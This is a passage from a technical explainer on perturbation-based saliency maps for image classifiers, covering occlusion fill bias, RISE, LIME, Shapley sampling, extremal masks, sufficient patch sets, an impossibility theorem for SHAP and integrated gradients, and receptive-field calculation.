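| Removes husky evidence when the classifier is very confident | 10, 2 | 7, 2 | 3 | 0.006 | 3 |
| Raises the wolf score | 4, 2 | 4, 5 | 0 | 0.61 | 3 |
| Lowers both scores equally | 4, 2 | 1, −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The logit is the right choice for finding evidence for a husky, but it can't show when covering a window changes the label by raising another class's score. If covering the window lowers all the scores, the drop in the logit also looks like a loss of husky evidence. The probability is the number users usually see, but drops in it shrink as the classifier becomes more confident, just as its gradient does, and this may be the only reason some maps are blank.

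The margin shows how close the decision came to changing, since it turns negative exactly when another class scores higher than the original one. With more than two classes, the strongest rival may differ from one window to the next, so neighbouring scores can compare the original class with different rivals. A map explaining why the label was "husky" rather than "wolf" should use the husky logit minus the wolf logit at every position. Each run produces all the logits, so it is simplest to save them all and draw more than one map.

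### The square is also an input

The main fault of occlusion is that it tests the classifier on unusual images. The training set probably contains few photographs with a grey square in them, so the classifier may respond to the square as well as to the loss of what lies beneath it.

To separate the two effects, let t(p) be the average output when the window holds content that could plausibly have been there, given the rest of the picture. The measured drop is then

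d(p) = [s(x) − t(p)] + [t(p) − s(x_p)].

The first bracket is the effect of losing the evidence, and the second is the effect of the fill. Suppose the original output is 0.90, the average output over plausible contents of the region is 0.85, and the output with a grey square is 0.60. The map records a drop of 0.30, of which 0.05 comes from the lost evidence and 0.25 from the fill, but occlusion alone measures only the total.

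A freight-car photograph from Agarwal and Nguyen shows how large the second bracket can be. Covering part of the car with a grey square reduced the predicted probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out parts of the background, with the car still present, reduced it to 0.003.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either at random or in the order given by a gradient map. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50 and deleted them for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A transformer can run on an incomplete set of patches because each patch is labeled with its position, whereas a convolutional network needs a full grid of pixels.

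With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit a picture covered in black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the patches with the lowest gradients first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new labels were largely unrelated to the original. ViT-S kept its original prediction on far more images, and when its prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the original.

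Changing the fill didn't solve the problem. Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur reduced the bias but left many objects recognisable. Larger patches also reduced the bias, but ResNet-50 was still affected at every size from 14 to 56 pixels.

These tests overstate the problem for a single sliding window, because an image half covered in scattered black patches has many more artificial edges than an image with one 29-pixel square, which covers only 1.7% of the area. In a closer test, Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel grey square over 1,000 photographs and measured the change in probability when the square lay outside the box around the object. The average change was 0.09, compared with 0.04 when a generative model filled the same window. Perhaps half of the effect outside the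 object therefore came from the grey square, and some of the remaining 0.04 may reflect real use of the background. An effect of this size can surround an object with a false halo but probably can't hide a strong peak.

### Reducing the bias

Deleting patches is the best option if the classifier is already a vision transformer. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples in which transformers classified partly deleted images correctly but ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions. However, the window must follow the transformer's patch grid. Jain and colleagues deleted every patch that a misaligned window touched, which removes slightly more than the intended area.

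Black patches can also bias transformers. Jain and colleagues found much less bias in ViT-S than in ResNet-50 under black patches, but Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain-scan transformer whose prediction changed from "tumour" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible. A medical classifier with few classes has no obviously wrong label such as "crossword puzzle" to predict, so the bias can look like a diagnosis.

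Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class on clean and on masked images, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q_c log(q_c/p_c), where p_c and q_c are the frequencies of class c before and after masking. If a classifier labels 50% of clean scans and 90% of masked scans healthy, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Identical frequencies give 0. The divergence can overestimate the bias if masking removed some tumours, which would justify more "healthy" answers, and underestimate it if errors in opposite directions cancel out. The researchers report that the skew persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

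Retraining the classifier on masked images reduces the bias. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with half of each image's patches black, its predictions became much more stable. But the retrained network is a different classifier, so its map may not explain the original's decisions.

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation than retraining. It leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logit vector z with Wz + b. Training on pairs of clean and masked images fits the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction on the masked image matches the original prediction on the clean one. MCal was often competitive with retraining on their medical data. However, the target is still the original prediction even when masking has removed the evidence for it. This calls for caution, because a correction that fits the target too well would hide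 real effects of removing a region.

### Generated fill

Another way to reduce the bias is to fill the window with realistic content. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, an inpainting network that completes a missing part of a picture from its surroundings. They left the rest of the sliding-window method unchanged and compared the two fills on ResNet-50, using 2,000 photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

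On ImageNet, the researchers drew a box around the highlighted area and compared it with the true box around the object. The error was 41.9% with grey and 38.95% with inpainting. Taking the whole image as the box gives an error of about 39%, so neither map helped locate the object. Inpainting made a clearer difference in pixel flipping, which was scored by the average probability that remained (lower is better). On Places365, inpainting scored 0.194, while grey scored 0.256, worse than the 0.215 for a random map. The inpainting maps also changed less with window size on two of three similarity measures. These gains are modest, and the pixel flipping itself used grey, so it shares the fault it is supposed to detect.

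Generated fill also changes what the drop measures. In the freight-car photograph, the inpainter filled the hidden part of the car with more car. A small drop then shows that the surroundings were enough to reconstruct the missing part, but the classifier may still have relied on that part in the original image. This could also hide a shortcut. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, an inpainter will probably replace a covered patch of snow with more snow, and the map will give the snow almost no importance.

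Inpainting works best when the window hides a whole object and leaves plenty of background. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only a bird and used DeepFill-v1 to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks, so this fill is unsuitable for keep-only scores. A single completion is also at best one sample of what could have been there, whereas t(p) averages over many. The map also depends on a second network with its own training data and errors. An inpainter trained on holiday photographs may fill in a brain scan unrealistically, and the user would notice only by inspecting the filled images.

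### Redundant evidence

Even with a perfect fill, occluding one region at a time can miss redundant evidence. In a photograph of two seals, covering either one may leave the score unchanged because the other is still visible, so neither appears to matter, as in the min(1, a + b) example. A larger window helps only if it can cover both seals at once, which is impractical when they are in opposite corners. Many-region masking addresses this by removing several regions together.

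Interaction between regions can also inflate the scores. In the a × b example, the two regions' scores add up to 2 for an output of 1, while with min(1, a + b) they add up to 0. Unlike integrated-gradients scores, occlusion scores have no fixed total, and a region with twice the score of another doesn't necessarily supply twice the evidence. A low score means only that occluding that region alone barely lowered the classifier's output.

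### How the faults show up in a map

The clearest sign of a fill effect is a map that changes with the fill value. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The maps agreed little more than random ones. A sliding window should be more stable than LIME because it hides only one region at a time. Even so, comparing maps made with black, grey and white fills is as useful as comparing baselines for integrated gradients.

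When the window hides a dog's face and leaves a ball visible, "tennis ball" is a reasonable prediction. A prediction of "maze" or "crossword puzzle" suggests that the classifier is responding to the fill. So does an output that drops almost as much when the window covers empty background as when it covers the object.

Masking random regions provides a useful comparison. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compared the loss of accuracy from this with the loss from masking regions that its maps had linked to the task. Masking the selected regions usually reduced accuracy more, but on a finer grid of 56 by 56 cells, random masking sometimes had the larger effect. The researchers suggest that the masked images may have become too unusual, and they do not consider their masking tests conclusive.

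When the map is blank despite a confident prediction, the likely causes are redundant evidence in the image, a window that is too small, or a probability that stays near 1. If the user saved the logits, they can check for a stuck probability by redrawing the map from the logits, without running the network again. If the map is still blank, the next thing to try is a larger window.

Diffuse maps are harder to interpret. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) used input perturbation to compare networks of different depths in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*. The shallowest networks had maps spread across the image, while deeper ones focused on parts such as a dog's face. The researchers suggest that shallow networks draw on more scattered evidence, but the trend was small among networks of equal accuracy. A network that is sensitive to any perturbation would also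 produce a spread-out map, and comparing several fills is one way to tell the two explanations apart.

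## Masking many regions at once

In the photograph of two seals, hiding both at once would reveal the evidence that occlusion misses, but the user rarely knows in advance which regions to hide together. Trying every combination is infeasible because even a 7 by 7 grid has about 560 trillion combinations of hidden and visible cells. Many-region methods therefore sample combinations at random, fit a simple model to the sampled outputs, or search for the mask that best preserves or destroys the classification.

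### Random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides about half of the image at random, several thousand times. A pixel gets a high score if the classifier's output tends to be high when that pixel is visible. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) lists the standard settings for ResNet-50 as 8,000 masks, a 7 by 7 grid and a probability of 0.5 that a cell stays visible.

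To make a mask, the software sets each grid cell to 1 (keep) with probability p and to 0 (hide) otherwise. It enlarges the grid by interpolation until it is slightly larger than the image, then crops it at a random position. The interpolation softens the edges of the hidden areas. The random crop moves the cell borders from one mask to the next, so the finished map is smoother than one made with a fixed 7 by 7 grid.

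Let M_k be the kth of N masks, f the fill and x_k = M_k x + (1 − M_k) f the masked image. The score of pixel i is

A_i = (1/(N p)) Σ_k M_k(i) s(x_k).

This is the average output, weighted by how visible pixel i was in each mask. In the min(1, a + b) example with p = 0.5, a and b each score 1, because the output is 1 whenever either is visible. Empty background scores 0.75, the average output over all masks. RISE therefore finds the redundant evidence that occlusion misses. But irrelevant pixels don't score zero, so only the differences within a map are informative.

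The best value of p, the probability that a mask leaves a region visible, depends on how the classifier combines evidence from different regions. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever at least one of n goldfish is visible. The average output is 1 over masks that show a given fish and 1 − (1 − p)^n over masks that show a given patch of background, so the fish scores higher by (1 − p)^n. With ten fish, that margin is 0.001 at p = 0.5 and 0.35 at p = 0.1. If the classifier instead outputs 1 only when three particular regions are all visible, each of them scores p²(1 − p) higher than the background, which is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and 0.009 at p = 0.1.

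Brunke and colleagues found the goldfish problem in a real photograph. They ran RISE on ResNet-50 three times with independent sets of 32,768 masks, about four times the standard number, and counted a map as converged if the three versions were similar enough. With several goldfish in the picture, the maps never came close to converging at p = 0.5, and at p = 0.1 they converged only towards the end of the run. The researchers suggest the same explanation, that half an image nearly always shows at least one fish.

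Only 389 of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs gave converged maps at p = 0.5. This count only roughly indicates how often RISE is unstable, because it depends on the distance threshold. The researchers set the threshold at the most common distance in their sample and checked it by eye. A user can make a similar check without extra runs by splitting the masks in half and comparing the maps from each half.

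### Fitting a simple model

LIME fits an explicit formula to the classifier's outputs on masked images. It first divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SLIC, a common algorithm for this, assigns each pixel to the nearest of a set of centres, measuring distance in both colour and position. It then recomputes the centres and repeats both steps until the centres stop changing much.

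For the kth masked image, let z_kj be 1 if superpixel j is visible and 0 if it is hidden. LIME chooses a constant b and weights w_j that minimise

Σ_k π_k [s(x_k) − b − Σ_j w_j z_kj]²,

where π_k is larger for masks that leave more of the image intact. The weight w_j is the score of superpixel j.

The two-region examples show what such a fit can and can't represent. The table uses all four masks with equal weights π_k.

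| Visible regions | Output of min(1, a + b) | Fitted value | Output of a × b | Fitted value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Only a, or only b | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

Both fits give a and b a weight of 0.5, although either region is enough in the first case and both are necessary in the second. Only the constant and the errors differ. A poor fit means that the regions interact, so it helps to check how well the formula predicts the masked outputs before treating its weights as an explanation.

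With enough masks, LIME and RISE rank the regions identically if all the masks have equal weight and each region is visible independently with the same probability p. Under these conditions, LIME's w_j approaches the average output with region j visible minus the average output with it hidden. RISE's score for the region approaches the overall average output plus (1 − p) times that difference.

### Shapley values by sampling

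LIME's weights depend on how the user samples and weights the masks. The Shapley value removes that choice by fixing the weight of every combination. Let v(S) be the output when only the regions in S are visible, and let n be the number of regions. The Shapley value of region i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i in a random order.

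Software can estimate φ_i by revealing the regions in T random orders, rather than all possible orders, and averaging the change in the output when region i is revealed. Within each order, the changes for all regions add up to v(all) − v(none), so the estimates have the correct total however small T is. Their random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. With 49 regions, 8,000 runs allow about 163 orders. If a region's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.2, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.016.

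Kernel SHAP gets the same values from a weighted regression like LIME's. A mask with |z| visible regions gets the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |z|) × |z| × (n − |z|)],

where C(n, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. The weight is infinite for the full and empty images, which forces the formula to match the classifier's output on both. With 49 regions, all the masks that keep a single region have a combined weight of 1, compared with 0.08 for all the masks that keep 24. Software therefore often starts with nearly full and nearly empty masks, although this turns out to be a poor use of a limited number of runs.

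### What changes the result most

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated these methods into their parts and tested over 300 combinations of those parts on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They covered each photograph in ten steps, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest-scoring ones. They then subtracted the average output of the second run from that of the first, in percentage points. A larger difference means that the map ranked the pixels better.

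| Masks | Runs | RISE scoring | LIME scoring | SHAP scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide one region at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Keep one region at a time | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Random | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

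The number and type of masks mattered far more than the scoring formula. Most of the gain came within the first 400 runs. LIME and SHAP collapsed at 50 random masks because the fit has 50 unknowns (49 weights and a constant), which leaves no spare data to average out noise.

Starting with nearly full and nearly empty masks is the usual choice for SHAP scoring, but it did badly even with SHAP scoring. With 49 regions, 4,000 runs cover every mask that hides or keeps only one or two regions, but only about 4% of those that hide or keep only three, so almost none of the runs test middle-sized combinations. Pihlgren and Främling multiplied both sides of the regression by the SHAP weight. This differs from the usual weighted fit, so the SHAP column is only a rough guide to Kernel SHAP.

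The shape of the regions also mattered. Averaged over all types of mask, RISE scoring reached 15.9 with a square grid and a single score per cell. Blending the scores of neighbouring cells to give each pixel its own score raised this to 17.6. Superpixels gave 18.0 without blending and 18.8 with it. A comparison of LIME and RISE as packaged tools may therefore be a comparison of superpixels and squares.

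The choice of fill also changes the map, and this is a more serious problem here than with a single sliding window. Brunke and colleagues compared black, grey, white, average-colour and blurred fills, using only images whose maps had converged. In one photograph, the map highlighted a bird's left wing with one fill and its feet with another. In a group photograph, the number of highlighted people changed with the fill.

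They conclude that current perturbation methods are too unreliable for practical use. That goes further than their evidence, because they illustrate the effect of the fill with selected pictures and don't measure how often changing the fill changes the main region. A more moderate conclusion is that a RISE map needs to be computed with at least two fills and checked for convergence before anyone relies on it.

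### Searching for the best mask

If the classifier's gradients are available, software can adjust a mask directly instead of averaging over random ones. Fong and Vedaldi's meaningful perturbation method, from 2017, does this by giving every pixel a value m(u) between 0 (fully blurred) and 1 (untouched). As Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, restate it, the method looks for the mask that maximises

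Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ‖m‖₁ − β R(m).

Here Φ is the output, m ⊗ x is the masked image, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, and R(m) measures how irregular the mask's shape is. The first term rewards a high output, the second a small visible area, and the third a smooth mask. The smoothness term is necessary because a search over arbitrary masks tends to find odd patterns that exploit weaknesses in the network and are poor evidence of how it normally classifies images.

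This preservation version looks for evidence to keep. A deletion version looks for a small region whose removal lowers the output, and a combined version maximises Φ(m ⊗ x) − Φ((1 − m) ⊗ x). These versions can select very different areas, as Dabkowski and Gal showed with their seal example. When either of two regions is enough to preserve the output, the preservation version chooses between them arbitrarily.

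The main difficulty is choosing λ and β. Suppose the best masks covering 5%, 10% and 20% of an image give outputs of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. With smoothness ignored and area measured as a fraction of the image, the 20% mask scores best at λ = 0.5, the 10% mask at λ = 4 and the 5% mask at λ = 8. The classifier is the same in all three cases, so the size of the highlighted region mostly reflects the choice of λ.

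Fong and colleagues' extremal perturbations fix the area instead. For each area a, a fraction of the image's |Ω| pixels, the method solves

m_a = the mask that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x), subject to ‖m‖₁ = a|Ω| and m being smooth.

It then reports the smallest a for which Φ(m_a ⊗ x) reaches a chosen level Φ₀, such as the output for the whole image. The user now chooses an output level, which is easier to interpret than λ.

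To enforce the area, the software sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a list of (1 − a)|Ω| zeros followed by a|Ω| ones. It adds a heavy penalty for the squared difference, which pushes the mask towards the right area and towards values of 0 or 1. For smoothness, it builds the mask from a coarser one, m̄, using

m(u) = max over v of k(u − v) m̄(v),

where k is a bump with a peak of 1. Ordinary blurring would lower an isolated 1 to a fraction. Taking the maximum leaves it at 1, and the mask still can't change faster than k does. In practice, a softened version of the maximum spreads the gradient over more pixels and makes the search easier.

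Fong and colleagues used mask areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on VGG-16, with 1,600 steps for each. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher score than the whole photograph, and removing about 20% lowered the score as much as blurring everything. The higher score could mean that the rest of the picture contained evidence against "porcupine", or that the search had found a mask that suits the network unusually well. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

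In principle, no smooth mask smaller than the extremal mask reaches Φ₀. But this holds only if the search finds the true maximum, and gradient steps can stop at a local one. Running the search from several starting masks would show how much the result depends on the start. A separate search produces the mask for each area, so the 10% mask may not contain the 5% one.

### Better starting points and learned rankings

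Another approach divides the image into regions and ranks them by greedy search. It tests every region alone and keeps the best, then tests each remaining region together with those already kept, adding the best each time until all are ranked. With 64 regions, this takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 tests. The weakness is the first step, which tests each region alone. In the a × b example, neither region raises the output by itself, so this step doesn't favor either.

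*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two ways to find a better starting point. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and starts the greedy search from the best combination. TRACE looks for the best set of exactly k regions. It samples many sets, keeps those with the highest outputs, raises the probability of drawing the regions they contain, and samples again. A random choice of 10 regions from 64 includes a given pair about 2% of the time, so a few hundred samples in the first round should include a necessary pair several times.

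Gu and colleagues report that these starting points improved the rankings for ResNet-101 and two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They measured this partly by insertion, which reverses pixel flipping by adding regions to a blank image in order of rank and recording how fast the output rises. The search maximises the output for partly blank images, so a good insertion score shows that the search works but is weaker evidence that the ranking describes how the classifier behaves on ordinary photographs.

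The same objection applies more strongly to *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026), because its method is trained on the scores used to test it. The paper trains a second network to produce a map in a single forward pass, using insertion and deletion scores as the training signal. Sorting pixels by score makes training difficult because a small change in the scores either leaves the order unchanged or changes it abruptly. The method, AHA, replaces the sorted order with a table giving the probability that each region belongs at each rank. Adding up each region's probabilities for the first k ranks gives a soft mask of the top k regions, through which gradients can flow.

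The researchers report consistent quantitative improvements and maps that follow object outlines closely. But an explainer network that has learned where objects usually are could draw a convincing outline even when the classifier relied on the background. The researchers vary the size of the regions during training to discourage pixel-level shortcuts, but the explainer could still rely on the usual locations of objects. AHA also has an option to take a few gradient steps through the classifier for each new image, which should help make the map depend on the classifier.

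### Several sets can each be enough

All these methods produce one map or one mask, but several different sets of regions can each be sufficient for the same classification. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched for such sets in 13 networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and hid patches by blurring them. A set of visible patches counted as sufficient if it gave at least 90% of the original probability and no smaller subset of it did. Their beam search extended only the five most promising combinations at each step, so it can miss some sets.

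They also removed patches from each sufficient set and counted the partial sets that still gave at least half the original probability. The table shows averages per image. A distilled transformer learned partly by imitating a convolutional network.

| Network | Sufficient sets found | Patches per set | Partial sets with at least half the probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
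| ResNet-50 with newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (modernised convolutional network) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Jiang and colleagues describe the older convolutional networks and distilled transformers as disjunctive, meaning that any of several small sets of patches is enough to support the label. Removing a patch from one of these sets usually lowers confidence a lot. Swin-T and DeiT-S are more compositional, since they combine evidence from more patches and lose confidence gradually as patches are removed. ConvNeXt-T has features of both. The sets can overlap, so eleven sets don't necessarily mean eleven unrelated reasons for the label.

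Much of the difference came from normalisation, the step that rescales values inside a network. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, while layer normalisation rescales across channels. Switching a modified ConvNeXt-T from layer to batch normalisation reduced the number of partial sets from 3,090 to 673. The average size of the sufficient sets hardly changed (6.56 and 6.50 patches), so the drop did not come from smaller sets having fewer subsets. A similar change in Swin-T had a similar effect.

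A single map can't represent these alternatives. Suppose a photograph shows two huskies, and two classifiers each need one eye region and one muzzle. The first needs both from the same dog, while the second also works with one dog's eyes and the other dog's muzzle. By symmetry, the Shapley value gives each of the four regions 0.25 for both classifiers. But covering the first dog's eyes and the second dog's muzzle makes only the first classifier fail. A list of sufficient sets shows the difference, because the first classifier has two sufficient pairs and the second has four.

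Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, criticise the fixed patches and the probability threshold, since a set can pass the threshold without making the original class the most probable one. With a threshold of 90% of the original probability, this can happen only if that probability was below about 0.56, because 90% of anything higher is more than half of the total. Their tool, ReX, requires the top class to stay the same. It divides the image into four parts, tests their combinations, subdivides the parts that preserve the class, and repeats this from 20 random starting divisions. It then adds pixels in order of estimated importance until the original class is again the most probable.

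They ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 15 networks, three from each of five families.

| Family | Average share of the image in the minimal set |
| --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA (very large vision transformers) | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% |

The sets were also in different places. Among the best networks from each family, the average overlap between two networks' sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical. Part of this difference could arise because ReX can find several sets for one image, but the study compared only each network's top-ranked set. Two networks could share the same sets but rank them differently. The sets for wrong classifications covered an additional 2.6% of the image, too small a difference to identify individual errors.

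The researchers suggest that the tiny sets in EVA and ConvNeXt may indicate overfitting. The evidence for this is thin, because these networks were also among the most accurate in the sample. ReX fills the rest of the image with a constant, so a network whose classification holds up against a blank background will have a small set for that reason alone. ReX also sets no minimum confidence, and the top class out of 1,000 can have a very low probability.

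### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

Better sampling can't fix a map that leaves out the information the user wants. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that a class of methods can't guarantee better results than random guessing on some questions about moderate changes to one input. Examples include whether brightening a pixel would raise the output and whether the output depends on that pixel at all.

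The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness means the same as for integrated gradients, except that the baseline can be a set of images whose outputs are averaged. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function and baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

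The first assumption is that the input x_j can vary continuously within some distance δ of its current value, and that the baseline includes values outside that range. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size with ReLU units satisfy the second assumption.

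Suppose a user wants to decide whether the model follows behaviour g₀ or behaviour g₁ near the image, and sees only the scores. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that follow g₀, and sensitivity the lowest over all models that follow g₁. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every possible rule for reading the scores. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, which is already the limit.

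The proof is easiest to follow with a model that depends on a single pixel. Linearity reduces the problem to one input, and completeness forces that pixel's score to equal f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the pixel's brightness is 0.8 and the baseline is 0, with f(0.8) = 1 and f(0) = 0, the score is 1 whether f is rising, falling or flat around 0.8. If f(0) changes to 1 and f stays the same around 0.8, the score becomes 0. Any score is therefore compatible with any local behaviour, because the score depends on f at a distant baseline, which is irrelevant to how f behaves near the input.

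This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might be regular enough to avoid it. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the simple models f(x) = ax^n − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the effect and identifying the inputs that mattered.

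The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient if the change is small enough, because the gradient measures the slope at the image itself. It doesn't apply to linear models either, because they behave the same way near the image as elsewhere. In the experiments, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes beat SHAP and integrated gradients on tabular data, but on images all five methods were close to guessing. The image tests used single pixels as inputs, which is harder than testing whole regions.

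The theorem also doesn't cover the effect of fully replacing a region with the baseline, because for a single fixed baseline it covers only changes that stop short of that baseline. Interaction between regions is the obstacle to determining the effect of full replacement, as in the two-region examples.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question first, then running the model enough times to answer it directly. To test whether an X-ray classifier depends on a watermark, one can vary the watermark's pixels, leave everything else unchanged and record how much the output changes.

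## Working out which pixels a feature-map position depends on

The receptive-field approach scores positions in a feature map, so it must map each position to pixels. The usual shortcut, upsampling, gives most of a position's score to the pixels directly beneath it. On a 7 by 7 grid over a 224-pixel image, those pixels form a square 32 pixels wide, but the position can depend on a far larger area. The network's architecture strictly limits that area, measurements show how much of it typically matters, and a layer-by-layer decomposition estimates which pixels mattered in a particular image.

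### The limit set by the architecture

Each position in a convolutional layer depends on a small window of positions in the layer below, each of which depends on a window in the layer below that. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the total. If layer l has a window k_l positions wide and moves it s_l positions at a time, the width of the receptive field in pixels is

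r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)).

A layer with a window of width k adds k − 1 of its input positions to the width of the receptive field. Neighbouring positions in that input are as many pixels apart as the product of the earlier layers' strides, so the field widens by k − 1 times that product in pixels.

A network with two convolutions and one pooling layer is small enough to work through by hand.

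| Layer | Window | Stride | Distance between its inputs | Pixels added | Receptive field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution | 3 × 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 |
| Pooling | 2 × 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 |
| Convolution | 3 × 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 |

Each position in the last layer depends on a square of 8 by 8 pixels. The strides multiply to 2, so the squares for neighbouring positions are shifted by 2 pixels and overlap heavily.

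Finding where each field lies also requires the padding p_l, the number of extra rows and columns that a layer adds at the top and left edges of its input. Let S be the product of all the strides, and let P = Σ_l p_l × (s_1 × … × s_(l−1)). Counting from 0, position u covers the pixels from

−P + uS to −P + uS + r − 1

in each direction. If both convolutions in the example have a padding of 1, P is 1 + 2 = 3. Position 5 then covers pixels 7 to 14, and position 6 covers 9 to 16. Position 0 covers −3 to 4, so three of its eight columns are padding and only five contain image pixels.

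Residual networks such as ResNet-50 also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past one or more convolutions and add it to their output. The path with the largest receptive field then determines the overall size, if every path has the same total stride and centre. Otherwise the size can vary between positions, and software has to trace each one separately. The formula also requires every layer to be local. Some networks average a feature map over the whole grid and use the result to rescale its channels, which makes every later position depend on the entire image.

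Araujo and colleagues calculate a receptive field of 212 pixels for VGG-16 after its last pooling layer and 483 pixels for the last layer of ResNet-50. Both networks have a total stride of 32, and the effective padding P is 90 for VGG-16 and 239 for ResNet-50. On a 224-pixel image, whose pixels run from 0 to 223, the top left position in VGG-16 covers pixels 0 to 121 along each axis, or 30% of the image. The central position covers pixels 6 to 217, or 90%.

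In ResNet-50, the first position's field runs from −239 to 243 and the last one's from −47 to 435. Both contain the whole image, so all 49 positions can depend on every pixel. PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 places some strides in different layers, so the same formula gives a field 427 pixels wide. Its top left position can't depend on the last 10 rows and columns, but that is too small a restriction to be useful.

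Earlier layers have much smaller fields. The table applies the formula to each stage of the original ResNet-50 design.

| Stage | Grid | Distance between positions | Receptive field | Share of the image a central position can depend on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 35 | 2% |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 291 | 100% |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 483 | 100% |

The guarantee is therefore strong in the first two stages but useless in the last two, which contain the features most closely related to the label. Newer convolutional networks tended to make this worse because their receptive fields were larger. Araujo and colleagues list a field of 195 pixels for AlexNet (2012) and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. A few networks, such as BagNets, keep the field small on purpose.

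### Why influence concentrates near the centre

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) explain in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that most of the influence on a position comes from the middle of its receptive field, because a central pixel can reach the position through many paths and a pixel at the edge through very few.

In one dimension, with windows 3 wide, a stride of 1 and every weight equal to 1, the numbers of paths from successive pixels are:

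- after one layer: 1, 1, 1
- after two layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- after three layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

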